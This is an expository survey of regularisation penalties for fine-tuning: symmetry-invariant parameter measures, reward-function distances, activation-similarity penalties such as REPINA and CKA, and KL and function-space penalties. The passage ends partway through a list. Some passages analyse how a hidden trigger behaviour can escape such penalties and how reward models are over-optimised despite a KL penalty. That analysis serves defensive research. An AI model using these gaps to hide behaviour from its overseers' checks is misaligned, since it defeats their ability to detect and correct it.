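Different gauge-fixing rules can rank non-equivalent networks differently. Suppose two ReLU networks, P and Q, each have two hidden neurons with one outgoing weight per neuron. Multiplying the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector by the absolute value of its outgoing weight gives 3 and 1 in P, and 2 and 2 in Q.

| Rule and measurement | P (3, 1) | Q (2, 2) |
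|---|---|---|
| Incoming length 1, sum of outgoing sizes | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Outgoing size 1, sum of squared incoming lengths | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Incoming length 1, weight decay | 10 + 2 = 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Balanced, weight decay | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

All four scores are invariant to rescaling. Two are the same for both networks, and two give Q the lower penalty. The last two rows use the same measurement, so only the rule determines whether Q has the lower penalty. The symmetry gives no reason to prefer either rule, so the designer has to decide whether one strong and one weak neuron are worse than two equal ones for the property of interest.

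The choice of rule may also affect training when the penalty stays the same. Castin and colleagues compared their method with RefLoRA, which also keeps BᵀB equal to AAᵀ but generally picks a different balanced pair. At rank 8 the two methods performed almost equally. At rank 128 on the mathematics data, RefLoRA's final training loss was 1.032, compared with 1.030 for ordinary LoRA and 1.014 for Castin and colleagues' method. A plausible reason is that Adam's coordinate-wise steps differ between balanced pairs related by a rotation. However, RefLoRA also begins with 100 steps of ordinary LoRA, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of pair.

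### Why some groups have no continuous rule

A penalty used in gradient descent should change continuously with the weights, so ideally the representative should too. This is easy for rescaling, because the balanced point moves continuously as long as no neuron's incoming or outgoing weights reach zero. But Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) show in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no rule for putting a list of vectors in a standard order is continuous everywhere, and neither is any rule for choosing a standard rotation when there are enough vectors.

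To see why, suppose two neurons each have two incoming weights, which makes them points in a plane. If we rotate the points half a turn about their midpoint, the neurons swap places. The start and the end then differ only in the order of the neurons, so the rule must give the same list for both. But the points never meet during the rotation, so a continuous rule must keep the same neuron first throughout. It therefore gives the reversed list at the end, which is a contradiction. On a line, two points cannot swap places without meeting, and sorting single numbers is continuous.

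Suppose a developer sorts neurons by their first weight and penalises the squared distance from the sorted pretrained weights, (1, 5) and (1.01, 0). If fine-tuning changes the first neuron to (1.02, 5), the order flips and the penalty jumps from almost zero to about 50. The gradient before the flip doesn't reflect this jump, because it measures only the slope at the current point. After the flip, the network has hardly changed, but the gradient pushes each neuron towards the other's old weights.

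Fixing the rotation causes similar jumps. One rule rotates all the vectors together until the first one points along the positive horizontal axis. It leaves (0.01, 0) and (0, 3) unchanged. If the first vector changes slightly to (−0.01, 0), the rule rotates both vectors by 180 degrees and the second becomes (0, −3). The impossibility result covers rotations and reflections together when there are more vectors than dimensions. A language model's residual stream usually meets this condition because the embedding matrix has a vector for every token in the vocabulary.

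A jump from one representative to another does no harm if the measurement is the same for both. The sum of squares, for example, does not depend on the order of the neurons. For other measurements, Dym and colleagues propose averaging over several representatives, giving each a weight that falls to zero where the choice of that representative becomes ambiguous. They tested this on handwritten digits, each stored as 100 points in random order. A classifier reached 25.5 per cent accuracy with the points left in random order and 85.6 per cent when they were sorted by horizontal position. Averaging over 25 sampled orderings raised accuracy to between 88.4 and 88.7 per cent, but the same method with a single ordering reached only about 75 per cent. These experiments reordered a network's inputs, not its neurons, so they provide little evidence of how much jumps would matter in a regulariser.

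### Reward functions: deriving the equivalence class first

In reinforcement learning, researchers worked out exactly which objects are equivalent before building a measurement. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each move from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with each step's reward weighted γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ < 1.

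Researchers often need to know how far a learned reward function is from the intended one. Ordinary distance is unsuitable: R and 100R rank all policies identically but can be far apart, whereas 0.001R and −0.001R rank them in opposite orders but are close together. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, start from a theorem about when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. They do so exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

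- **Scaling** multiplies all rewards by a positive number.
- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Along an endless path these terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence.
- **Redistribution** changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average. If an action leads to two states equally often, rewards of 0 and 10 are equivalent to 5 and 5.

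The measurement then has three stages: canonicalise, normalise and compare. Two lists of utilities express the same preferences, including preferences between gambles, if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For a choice among three options, (1, 2, 4) and (12, 14, 18) are equivalent in this way. Canonicalising subtracts the first entry from every entry, giving (0, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 6). Normalising divides each list by its Euclidean length, giving (0, 0.32, 0.95) for both, so the distance between them is zero. The reversed list (4, 2, 1) becomes (0, −0.55, −0.83), which is 1.98 from the other two, and the maximum possible distance is 2.

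Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had earlier introduced a distance of this kind called EPIC. It replaces R(s, a, s′) by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping that lowers R(s, a, s′) through Φ(s) raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the other terms cancel similarly. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, which ignores scale, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2).

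STARC distances also remove redistribution. One version replaces R(s, a, s′) by the average, over the outcomes S′ of action a, of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

where V(s) is the return from state s under some fixed policy. Dividing by a norm removes scale, and a second norm measures the distance.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d between reward functions R₁ and R₂ is sound and complete. Suppose policy π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R₂. The regret is the return under R₁ lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. Soundness means that the regret, as a fraction of the full range of returns under R₁, is at most a constant times d. Completeness means that for some such pair of policies, this fraction is at least another positive constant times d.

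Soundness is a form of separation, because two rewards whose disagreement could cause large regret cannot be close. Completeness is a form of invariance, because two rewards must have zero distance if switching between them never causes regret. Both properties also tie the distance to how large the regret could be, which neither separation nor invariance does by itself.

EPIC has neither property. Because it ignores redistribution, it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically. It can also assign a small distance to rewards that disagree substantially. Suppose two rewards share entries of 100 and −100 for equally likely outcomes of the same action. These entries cancel in every policy's return but can dominate the correlation, so the distance may be small even if the rewards disagree about everything else.

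Gleave and colleagues instead wanted to bound regret in environments that nobody has seen yet. Redistribution preserves averages only for particular transition probabilities, so it can't be treated as an equivalence when those may change. The right equivalence class therefore depends on whether the environment can change. They also point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return and regret is zero. Covering unseen environments also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate.

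Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance above, which rose to 0.873 when L1 replaced the L2 norm. One other choice of norms, used with EPIC's canonical form, reduced the correlation to 0.052. The choice of norms therefore matters even when the designer knows the exact equivalence class.

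*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) appears to be the first paper to put EPIC into a training objective, and *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) uses an EPIC distance as a regulariser. In large environments, such distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimate may not be invariant even when the exact distance is. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, although the true distance is zero. A random reward scored 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the three rewards correctly. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, which adds to the estimate instead of averaging out. If such an estimate were used as a penalty, training might lower it by finding a reward that is easier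 to estimate, without bringing the reward closer to its target.

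## Comparing internal activations up to a transformation

A regulariser that compares a model in training with a reference model can first transform one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then penalise only the remaining difference. Gauge fixing instead moves each network to a standard form before measuring it.

### Squared distance without any transformation

On input x, the pretrained model has activation vector f_pre(x) at some layer, and the model in training has activation vector f_fin(x) at the same layer. The simplest penalty is the sum over inputs of ‖f_pre(x) − f_fin(x)‖², which Kaczér and colleagues used at every fifth layer.

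This sum can be large for two models with identical outputs. Rotating the residual stream by 90 degrees can take (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The squared distance between these vectors is 50, even though the layers that read the stream can undo the rotation exactly.

Requiring activations to match exactly may do little harm in practice. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, fine-tuned a vision-language model to control robots and penalised the mean squared distance between its activations and those of a frozen copy at all 24 layers. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that rewords instructions and swaps or moves objects, the success rate rose from 61.0 to 68.1 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for weight decay on the adapters. The model starts as an exact copy of its reference, so there is little to make the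 activations rotate during training.

Shrinking f_fin towards zero moves it away from its target when the reference is frozen, but if the model being trained produces both vectors, shrinking them reduces the distance between them. Self-other overlap fine-tuning, which *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) proposes to reduce deception, takes both vectors from the model being trained. It runs the model on a prompt about itself and on a matching prompt about someone else, then lowers a measure of dissimilarity between the two sets of activations. To check for overlap in other layers, the paper uses the mean squared error across all hidden MLP and attention layers.

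Suppose two activation vectors are (3, 4) and (4, 3), with a squared distance of 2. Multiplying both by 0.1 lowers the squared distance to 0.02, even though rescaling elsewhere in the network can sometimes keep the output the same. Dividing the squared distance by the sum of the two squared lengths gives 0.04 both before and after the multiplication. This ratio has the usual weakness that a large shared entry can hide a difference. For example, appending 100 to both original vectors lowers it to about 0.0001.

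The distance between the two activations needs no correction for rotation, because the symmetry rotates both together and preserves that distance. Rotating only one to match the other would be a mistake, since the same later layers process both. The experiment also tested each fine-tuned model for deception on 250 examples, and shrinking the activations without changing the function the model computes could not affect that result.

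### Minimising over a class of maps

To ignore harmless changes relative to a frozen reference, a designer can choose a set Φ of maps before training and use the penalty

R = min over φ in Φ of Σ‖f_pre(x) − φ(f_fin(x))‖²

If Φ contains only the identity, R is the squared distance. Each larger set ignores more changes.

Let X and Y be matrices whose rows are the pretrained and fine-tuned activations, one row per input. If Φ contains the rotations and reflections, finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. For an orthogonal matrix Q,

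‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·trace(QᵀYᵀX)

If the singular value decomposition of YᵀX is USVᵀ, the trace is largest at Q = UVᵀ, where it equals the nuclear norm ‖YᵀX‖∗. The penalty is therefore ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗, and training needs no inner search for Q.

For linear maps, R is the squared error of an ordinary least-squares regression of X on Y. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, the regression usually fits perfectly and R is zero. When φ is a small network, there is no formula for the best φ, so training has to fit it alongside the model. An imperfect fit makes the penalty too high.

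Suppose four inputs have the pretrained activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table gives R after five different changes.

| Change to the activations | Identity | Rotations | Linear maps | Small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 10⁻³ | 9.98 | 9.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Triple the second entry | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0) | 38 | 21.1 | 9 | 0 |
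| Set the second entry to zero | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the last change destroys information, because it gives the third and fourth inputs the same activation and no function can then tell them apart. Squared distance still gives this change the lowest penalty of the five. Small networks are the only class of φ that singles it out, but they give no penalty to the move onto a line. A later layer that reads the activations linearly cannot undo that move, even though a φ with three hidden neurons can.

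To ignore only symmetries, a designer should put only symmetries in Φ. For the residual stream, these are rotations combined with a positive scale, with the same rotation and scale at every layer. Fitting one Q to all layers means replacing YᵀX with its sum over the layers. Fitting a separate Q to each layer never gives a higher penalty, but it also ignores changes that are not symmetries.

### REPINA

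In *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) proposed this penalty, which they named REPINA, to prevent fine-tuning from discarding information that other tasks might need. They tested two versions on the 2018 language model BERT-large. One used the identity at layer 5, 10 or 20, and the other fitted a two-layer network φ to the last layer.

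The better of the two versions beat all five baselines on 10 of 13 text classification tasks. The identity version beat them all on 7 tasks and the network version on 9. Simpler methods did best on the other three tasks. Adding noise to the training inputs won on one, and penalising distance from the pretrained weights won on two.

On the seven tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.7 points for the identity and 2.0 for the network. On the other six tasks, the average gains were 4.3 and 4.5 points, but most of this came from one dataset, SciTail, where ordinary fine-tuning scored only 71.6 and every other baseline scored at least 86.5. On the remaining five tasks, the average gains were about 0.7 and 0.8 points.

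These averages leave out failed runs, in which the model did little better than always guessing the most common class. In the version published in 2023, Razdaibiedina and colleagues report that including the failed runs would have favoured their method, putting the identity version 2.6 points ahead of the best baseline.

The results are weak evidence that ignoring more transformations helps. The network version scored only about 0.4 points higher than the identity version on average, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came from a task with 277 evaluation examples. The two versions also penalised different layers, so the choice of layer could explain the difference in scores.

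### What a fitted map can cancel

REPINA uses φ to map fine-tuned activations to pretrained ones, but not the reverse, so it doesn't penalise anything the fine-tuned model adds if φ can discard it. Suppose the pretrained activations use only the first of two entries, and the fine-tuned model sets the second to 100 whenever a trigger phrase appears. The activation changes from (3, 0) to (3, 100), but a φ that drops the second entry gives R = 0.

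Penalising the error of predicting f_pre from f_fin suits a developer who wants to keep old knowledge while the model learns something new. A developer who wants to prevent new hidden behaviour also needs to penalise the error of predicting f_fin from f_pre. That error falls when f_fin shrinks, so it has to be divided by the size of f_fin. If only rotations are allowed, one penalty covers both directions, because rotating Y to fit X leaves the same distance as rotating X to fit Y.

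The other gap is that φ is applied only in the penalty, not in the network. If f_fin = 10⁻³·f_pre, the map that multiplies by 10³ gives R = 0, but the later layers still receive the small activations. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 after layer 10, and layer 11 adds a vector of length 10. Shrinking the stream to length 0.1 barely affects what layer 11 computes, because RMSNorm restores the scale of its input. Layer 11 therefore still adds a vector of length about 10, which is now about 100 times as long as the stream it is added to. The model's outputs could change completely while the penalty stays at zero. A designer can prevent this by fitting one scale to all layers together, as with the rotation, or by leaving scaling out of Φ.

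### Centred kernel alignment as a penalty

Another approach avoids fitting a map by comparing relations between inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, starts by subtracting the average activation from each model's activations. It then lists the inner products between the activations of every pair of inputs, one list per model, and takes the cosine similarity between the two lists. With Frobenius norms and centred X and Y, this is

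CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

CKA lies between 0 and 1. Rotating one model's activations preserves all their inner products, and multiplying the activations by c multiplies every inner product by c², which leaves the cosine unchanged. Other linear maps generally change CKA. In the four-input example, CKA is 1 for the quarter turn and the shrinkage, 0.62 for the tripling of the second entry, and 0.12 for the move onto a line.

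However, erasing the second entry leaves CKA at 0.97, because the first entry varies more and so dominates the inner products. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found CKA inadequate on a benchmark that deletes some of the directions along which activations vary, while Procrustes distance performed consistently well.

Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, adapted an image classifier to five medical datasets. One of their methods penalises 1 − CKA directly. The other, RepSim, compares the covariance matrices C_pre and C_fin of the two models' activations through the penalty

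‖C_fin − QᵀC_preQ‖²

where Q is a learned orthogonal matrix. The table averages over the datasets, using accuracy for three and mean average precision for two.

| Method | Average score | CKA with pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.0 | 0.52 |
| Penalty on 1 − CKA | 68.8 | 0.76 |
| RepSim | 71.0 | 0.68 |

The direct CKA penalty lowered the score by almost 7 points on each of the chest X-ray and endoscopy datasets, and by at most 1.4 on the other three. RepSim kept more of the accuracy and took about half as long to train, but its CKA on the chest X-rays was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

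RepSim's penalty has different invariances from CKA. Zu and colleagues drop the scale factor from their derivation, so doubling all the activations quadruples C_fin and changes the penalty. At the best Q, the penalty depends only on the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, which give the variance along each principal direction. Unlike CKA, it does not depend on which image has which activation. If fine-tuning shuffled the activations among the images, the covariance would stay the same even though the classifier could no longer identify what each image shows. RepSim may preserve CKA mainly because training starts at the pretrained model and the penalty discourages large changes.

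*Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a CKA term when training language models with 4-bit weights to imitate their full-precision originals. For Nemotron 3 Nano, training on KL divergence alone lowered the last layer's CKA with the original from 0.983 to 0.740. With the CKA term, it was 0.985. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the term raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems from 68.5 to 72.3 per cent, and on two other benchmarks by 1.6 and 1.9 points.

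The Nemotron results also show that lower CKA does not always mean worse performance. Before any imitation training, the 4-bit model scored 85.0 per cent on AIME. KL training lowered its CKA but raised its score to 87.9 per cent, and adding the CKA term raised the score only to 88.3 per cent.

CKA also needs enough inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs, standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated activations. For n inputs and d independent random features, CKA is roughly d/(d + n). With 128 images and 768 features, that is 0.86, so a penalty on 1 − CKA would stay small even if all similarity were lost. Real activations vary in fewer effective directions, which reduces the bias. A corrected version of CKA removes the bias, and Tu and colleagues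 largely avoid it by treating every token as a separate input.

### Changing CKA without changing what the network does

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving some of the activations far enough in one direction can make CKA very low. Suppose 10,000 inputs have activations spread evenly over 100 directions, and one activation of average length moves further and further away. CKA between the original and changed sets tends to about √100/10,000 = 0.001, even though the other 9,999 activations have not moved. The move does not affect later layers if their weights are orthogonal to its direction.

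They then tested whether training could use this freedom. They took an image classifier with 85.9 per cent accuracy and trained it further on two loss terms. One kept its outputs close to the original's, and the other pushed the CKA values between its layers towards a chosen target. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4 per cent after they lowered it. They also made the grid of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5 per cent. In the network with raised similarities, some images from a single class had moved far from the rest, which is the kind of change the theorem describes.

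Accuracy is a coarse measure of behaviour, and these experiments compared layers within one network, not a fine-tuned model with its reference. Davari and colleagues add that such changes may not occur in many applications of CKA. Using CKA as a regulariser is riskier than using it for analysis after training, because gradient descent directly optimises the CKA value.

With a frozen reference, the optimiser can keep CKA high by matching only the largest activations. Suppose the reference has one activation of length 100 and 1,000 of length 1 in other directions. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the long activation and keeps the others at length 1, CKA stays at about 0.99 or above however it rearranges them. Procrustes distance is somewhat less vulnerable because the short activations make up about 9 per cent of the sum of squared lengths (1,000 of 11,000), but at most about 1 per cent of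 the squared inner products on which CKA depends.

Later theory suggests that high CKA is more informative than low CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that high linear CKA implies high similarity under Procrustes matching with a free scale, but that duplicating features can drive CKA to zero. Replacing a neuron with nine copies, each with a ninth of its outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. However, it has the same effect on the inner products as tripling the neuron's activation, which lowered CKA to 0.62 in the four-input example. A few large activations can still produce high similarity under Procrustes matching, so this result does not rule out their keeping a CKA penalty low.

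Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance. But no measure was consistently best in a benchmark that compared more than 20 of them with differences in models' accuracy and predictions, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). Model stitching is a more direct test. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ substantially from similarity measured this way. For a fine-tuned model, a developer could feed its activations into the pretrained model's later layers without any φ, which would expose the thousandfold shrinkage that a linear φ cancels.

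## Penalties on the function instead of the parameters

A designer who compares only the outputs of two networks does not need to fit a map between their activations. A function-space penalty has the form

R(θ) = the average, over inputs x drawn from μ, of D(f_ref(x), f_θ(x))

where f_ref is a frozen reference network, f_θ is the network in training, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and μ is a probability distribution over inputs that the designer chooses.

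Like the KL penalty, R depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so it is invariant to every exact symmetry, including any that nobody has discovered. The designer therefore doesn't need to list the symmetries. R also has the same value for networks that compute the same function but lie on different orbits.

In the two-weight example, suppose the reference is (2, 3). The squared parameter distance to (6, 1) is 20, but R is zero because both networks output 6x for positive x. The squared distance to (2, 3.5) is only 0.25, but that network outputs 7x for positive x.

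Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, found a similar mismatch when they trained an image classifier from three random starting points. The three sets of parameters began far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs began almost the same and at first changed along almost the same path. In another training run, for most of training, the distance the parameters moved between successive passes through the data was negatively correlated with the change in outputs.

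### Squared output distance

The simplest choice of D is the squared Euclidean distance between output vectors. To estimate R, a developer runs both networks on a batch of inputs from μ and averages the squared distances. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred images were usually enough to estimate the distance to within a few per cent.

Benjamin and colleagues used a penalty on the function to stop a network from forgetting old tasks. The network learned eight versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, it almost completely forgot the first version. To prevent this, they stored 1,024 earlier examples along with the network's outputs on them, and penalised the distance between its current and stored outputs. This preserved accuracy on the first version better than further training on the same examples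 with their labels, possibly because that training overfitted the examples.

The penalty also did better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises the movement of each parameter according to its estimated importance for earlier tasks. Synaptic intelligence, another penalty on parameter movement, did better than both. But function-space penalties can save memory. For a network of this size, elastic weight consolidation stores about 1.15 million extra numbers, as many as there are pixels in 1,465 of the digit images.

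### Choosing how to compare outputs

A penalty that is invariant to parameter symmetries still requires a choice of which output differences to penalise. Squared distance between logits also penalises a constant shift across all classes, which the softmax cancels. For the two-class logits (2, 0) and (5, 3), the squared distance is 18 although the KL divergence is 0. Subtracting the average logit from each vector turns both into (1, −1), so the squared distance also becomes 0.

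The distance between centred logits can be large even when the predicted probabilities barely change. For example, changing the logits from (10, 0) to (20, 0) changes the centred logits from (5, −5) to (10, −10), a squared distance of 50. The probability of the first class rises only from 0.99995 to almost 1, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is below 0.001 in either direction.

Squared distance between probabilities has the opposite weakness. Suppose the reference gives a harmful token a probability of one in a million and fine-tuning raises this to one in a hundred, taking the difference from a single other token. The squared distance is only 0.0002. The KL divergence

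KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

is 0.082 if p is the new distribution and q the reference, and 0.010 the other way round. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

### KL divergence from a reference model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can compute the KL divergence exactly at each position in a text and then average over positions and texts. This requires running the frozen reference on the same text. With LoRA, as Kaczér and colleagues note, switching off the adapter turns the model in training back into the reference, so the developer need not keep a second copy in memory. For small parameter changes, the Fisher metric approximates the same divergence.

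In reinforcement learning, the texts usually come from the model being trained. A common estimate averages log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y) over sampled responses y, where π_θ(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to y. The distribution μ therefore changes during training, but the penalty remains invariant to symmetries because the distribution of sampled texts depends only on the function.

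The direction of the divergence also affects what the model learns. Suppose the fine-tuning data always contain a particular token in some context, the reference gives that token a probability of one in a million, and λ is 0.1. With KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the objective is lowest when the new model gives the token a probability of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With KL(π_θ‖π_ref), it is lowest at about 0.69, because this direction penalises the model more for giving probability to a token that the reference almost never uses.

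KL(π_ref‖π_θ) is the usual training loss on tokens sampled from the reference, apart from a constant. Penalising this divergence therefore resembles adding the reference's responses to the fine-tuning data.

### Priors over functions

Some function-space penalties use a prior instead of a reference network. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which parameter settings or functions are plausible before training, and the penalty is its negative logarithm. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the parameters. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) points out that weight decay is not a proper norm on functions.

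Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, evaluate the network at chosen inputs called context points. If the vector f lists one of the network's outputs at these points, its penalty is

(τ/2)·fᵀK⁻¹f

where τ sets the strength and K describes which outputs should vary together. They set K = HHᵀ + I, where each row of H contains the features that a fixed network computes for one context point. Suppose two context points each have a single feature equal to 1. Then K has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and fᵀK⁻¹f is 2/3 for outputs (1, 1) but 2 for outputs (1, −1). The penalty discourages different outputs for inputs with similar features.

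The penalty also pulls every output towards zero. For a classifier, zero logits mean equal probabilities, so the penalty favours uncertainty at context points far from the training data. But logits of (5, 5) also give equal probabilities, and their penalty is higher than that of (0, 0). Rudner and colleagues also add ordinary weight decay, so the full objective is not invariant to symmetries of the trained network, although the function-space part is.

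A different approach looks for the most probable function instead of the most probable parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, computes y = e^θ·x, and has a standard normal prior on θ. The most probable θ is 0, which gives a slope of 1. If a program stores the slope s = e^θ instead, the same prior has its peak at s = 0.37. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, remove this dependence on coordinates by dividing the prior density by

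√det(average over μ of J(x)ᵀJ(x))

where J(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. The peak is then at s = 0.37 in both coordinate systems.

The formula handles a change of coordinates, but it requires different parameters to give different functions, so it fails when a network has a continuous symmetry. For the two-weight network with positive weights, J(x) is (bx, ax) for positive x, and the determinant is proportional to b²a² − (ab)², which is zero. Dividing by its square root gives an infinite density at every setting of the weights.

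Qiu and colleagues report that their objective has trivial solutions of infinite density in neural networks and can take orders of magnitude more computation than a parameter penalty. They therefore developed an approximation that needs less computation. Ordinary parameter penalties often matched its accuracy, but the approximation tended to produce better-calibrated probabilities.

### Inputs that the average leaves out

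μ determines which changes in the function are penalised. If μ gives an input no weight, the network can produce any output there without raising the penalty. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) recommends context points that cover the inputs a deployed model might plausibly receive. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) warns that a penalty on a function's size could be meaningless if the sampled inputs do not reflect the function's complexity on the real input distribution.

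Rare inputs contribute little to a penalty averaged over inputs. Suppose a trigger phrase appears with probability 10⁻⁴ and changes the model's output by 10 nats. This adds 10⁻⁴ × 10 = 10⁻³ nats to the average, the same as a change of 0.001 nats on every input. A sample of 1,024 independent inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no trigger, in which case the estimated penalty is zero. The finding that a few hundred examples suffice therefore applies only to changes spread over many inputs.

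Rarity matters less when the fine-tuning data also come from μ, because the triggered behaviour then improves the task loss just as rarely. The penalty is weakest when triggers are more common in the fine-tuning data than in μ, or when a rare behaviour brings a very large gain. If the developer knows the trigger, putting half of μ's weight on inputs that contain it raises the penalty from 10⁻³ to 5 nats. Even if the outputs matched perfectly on every possible input, the mechanism that produces them would remain unconstrained.

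### Rare outputs with very high rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements, then train a language model to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The score U is the response's true quality V plus an error X. The KL penalty is meant to keep the language model's responses close to those for which the reward model is accurate.

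*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation when error in the reward makes it heavy-tailed. A reward U is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(su)·P(U > u) grows without limit as u increases, for every positive s.

The proof raises the probability of a reward above some large value t to c/t and scales down the other probabilities to compensate. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because an event with probability c/t now contributes more than t each time it happens. The KL divergence is approximately

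(c/t)·log(c/(t·P(U > t)))

where P is the probability under the starting model. If P(U > t) = t⁻³ and c = 10, the divergence is about 0.02 nats for t = 10,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. A model can therefore gain any amount of average reward at almost no cost in KL.

With the exponential tail P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same construction gives a KL divergence of almost 10 nats however large t is. Raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6 nats.

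The result for language models requires the starting model's average reward to be finite and the reward to depend only on the finished text. It does not require the error to be independent of true quality. If true quality V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. The average reward U can then rise without limit while the average of V ends up no higher than at the start.

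If X and V are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the average of V under the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail under weaker ones. For example, suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and X is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but selecting for extremely high U drives the average of V back to zero, because a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality.

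The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could still allow true quality to rise. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Scores from one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

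These tests covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed. Earlier experiments had still found that true quality eventually falls as a model optimises a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and quality, so light tails alone do not make a KL penalty sufficient. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure but could introduce other errors. For example, clipping the rewards of a stock-trading system would remove its incentive to avoid the largest losses.

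### Comparing constraints in fine-tuning

A KL penalty can use the fine-tuning data or separate examples of behaviour that the developer wants to preserve. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, used separate examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. For this they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses, and they compared seven ways of using such limited data or otherwise protecting the model's alignment. Three of these were:

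- **Data mixing**, which adds the examples to the fine-tuning data, sometimes with extra weight.
- **A KL penalty**, which keeps the model's predictions on the examples close to the original model's.
- **A representation constraint**, which penalises the mean squared distance between the two models' activations on the examples at every hidden layer.

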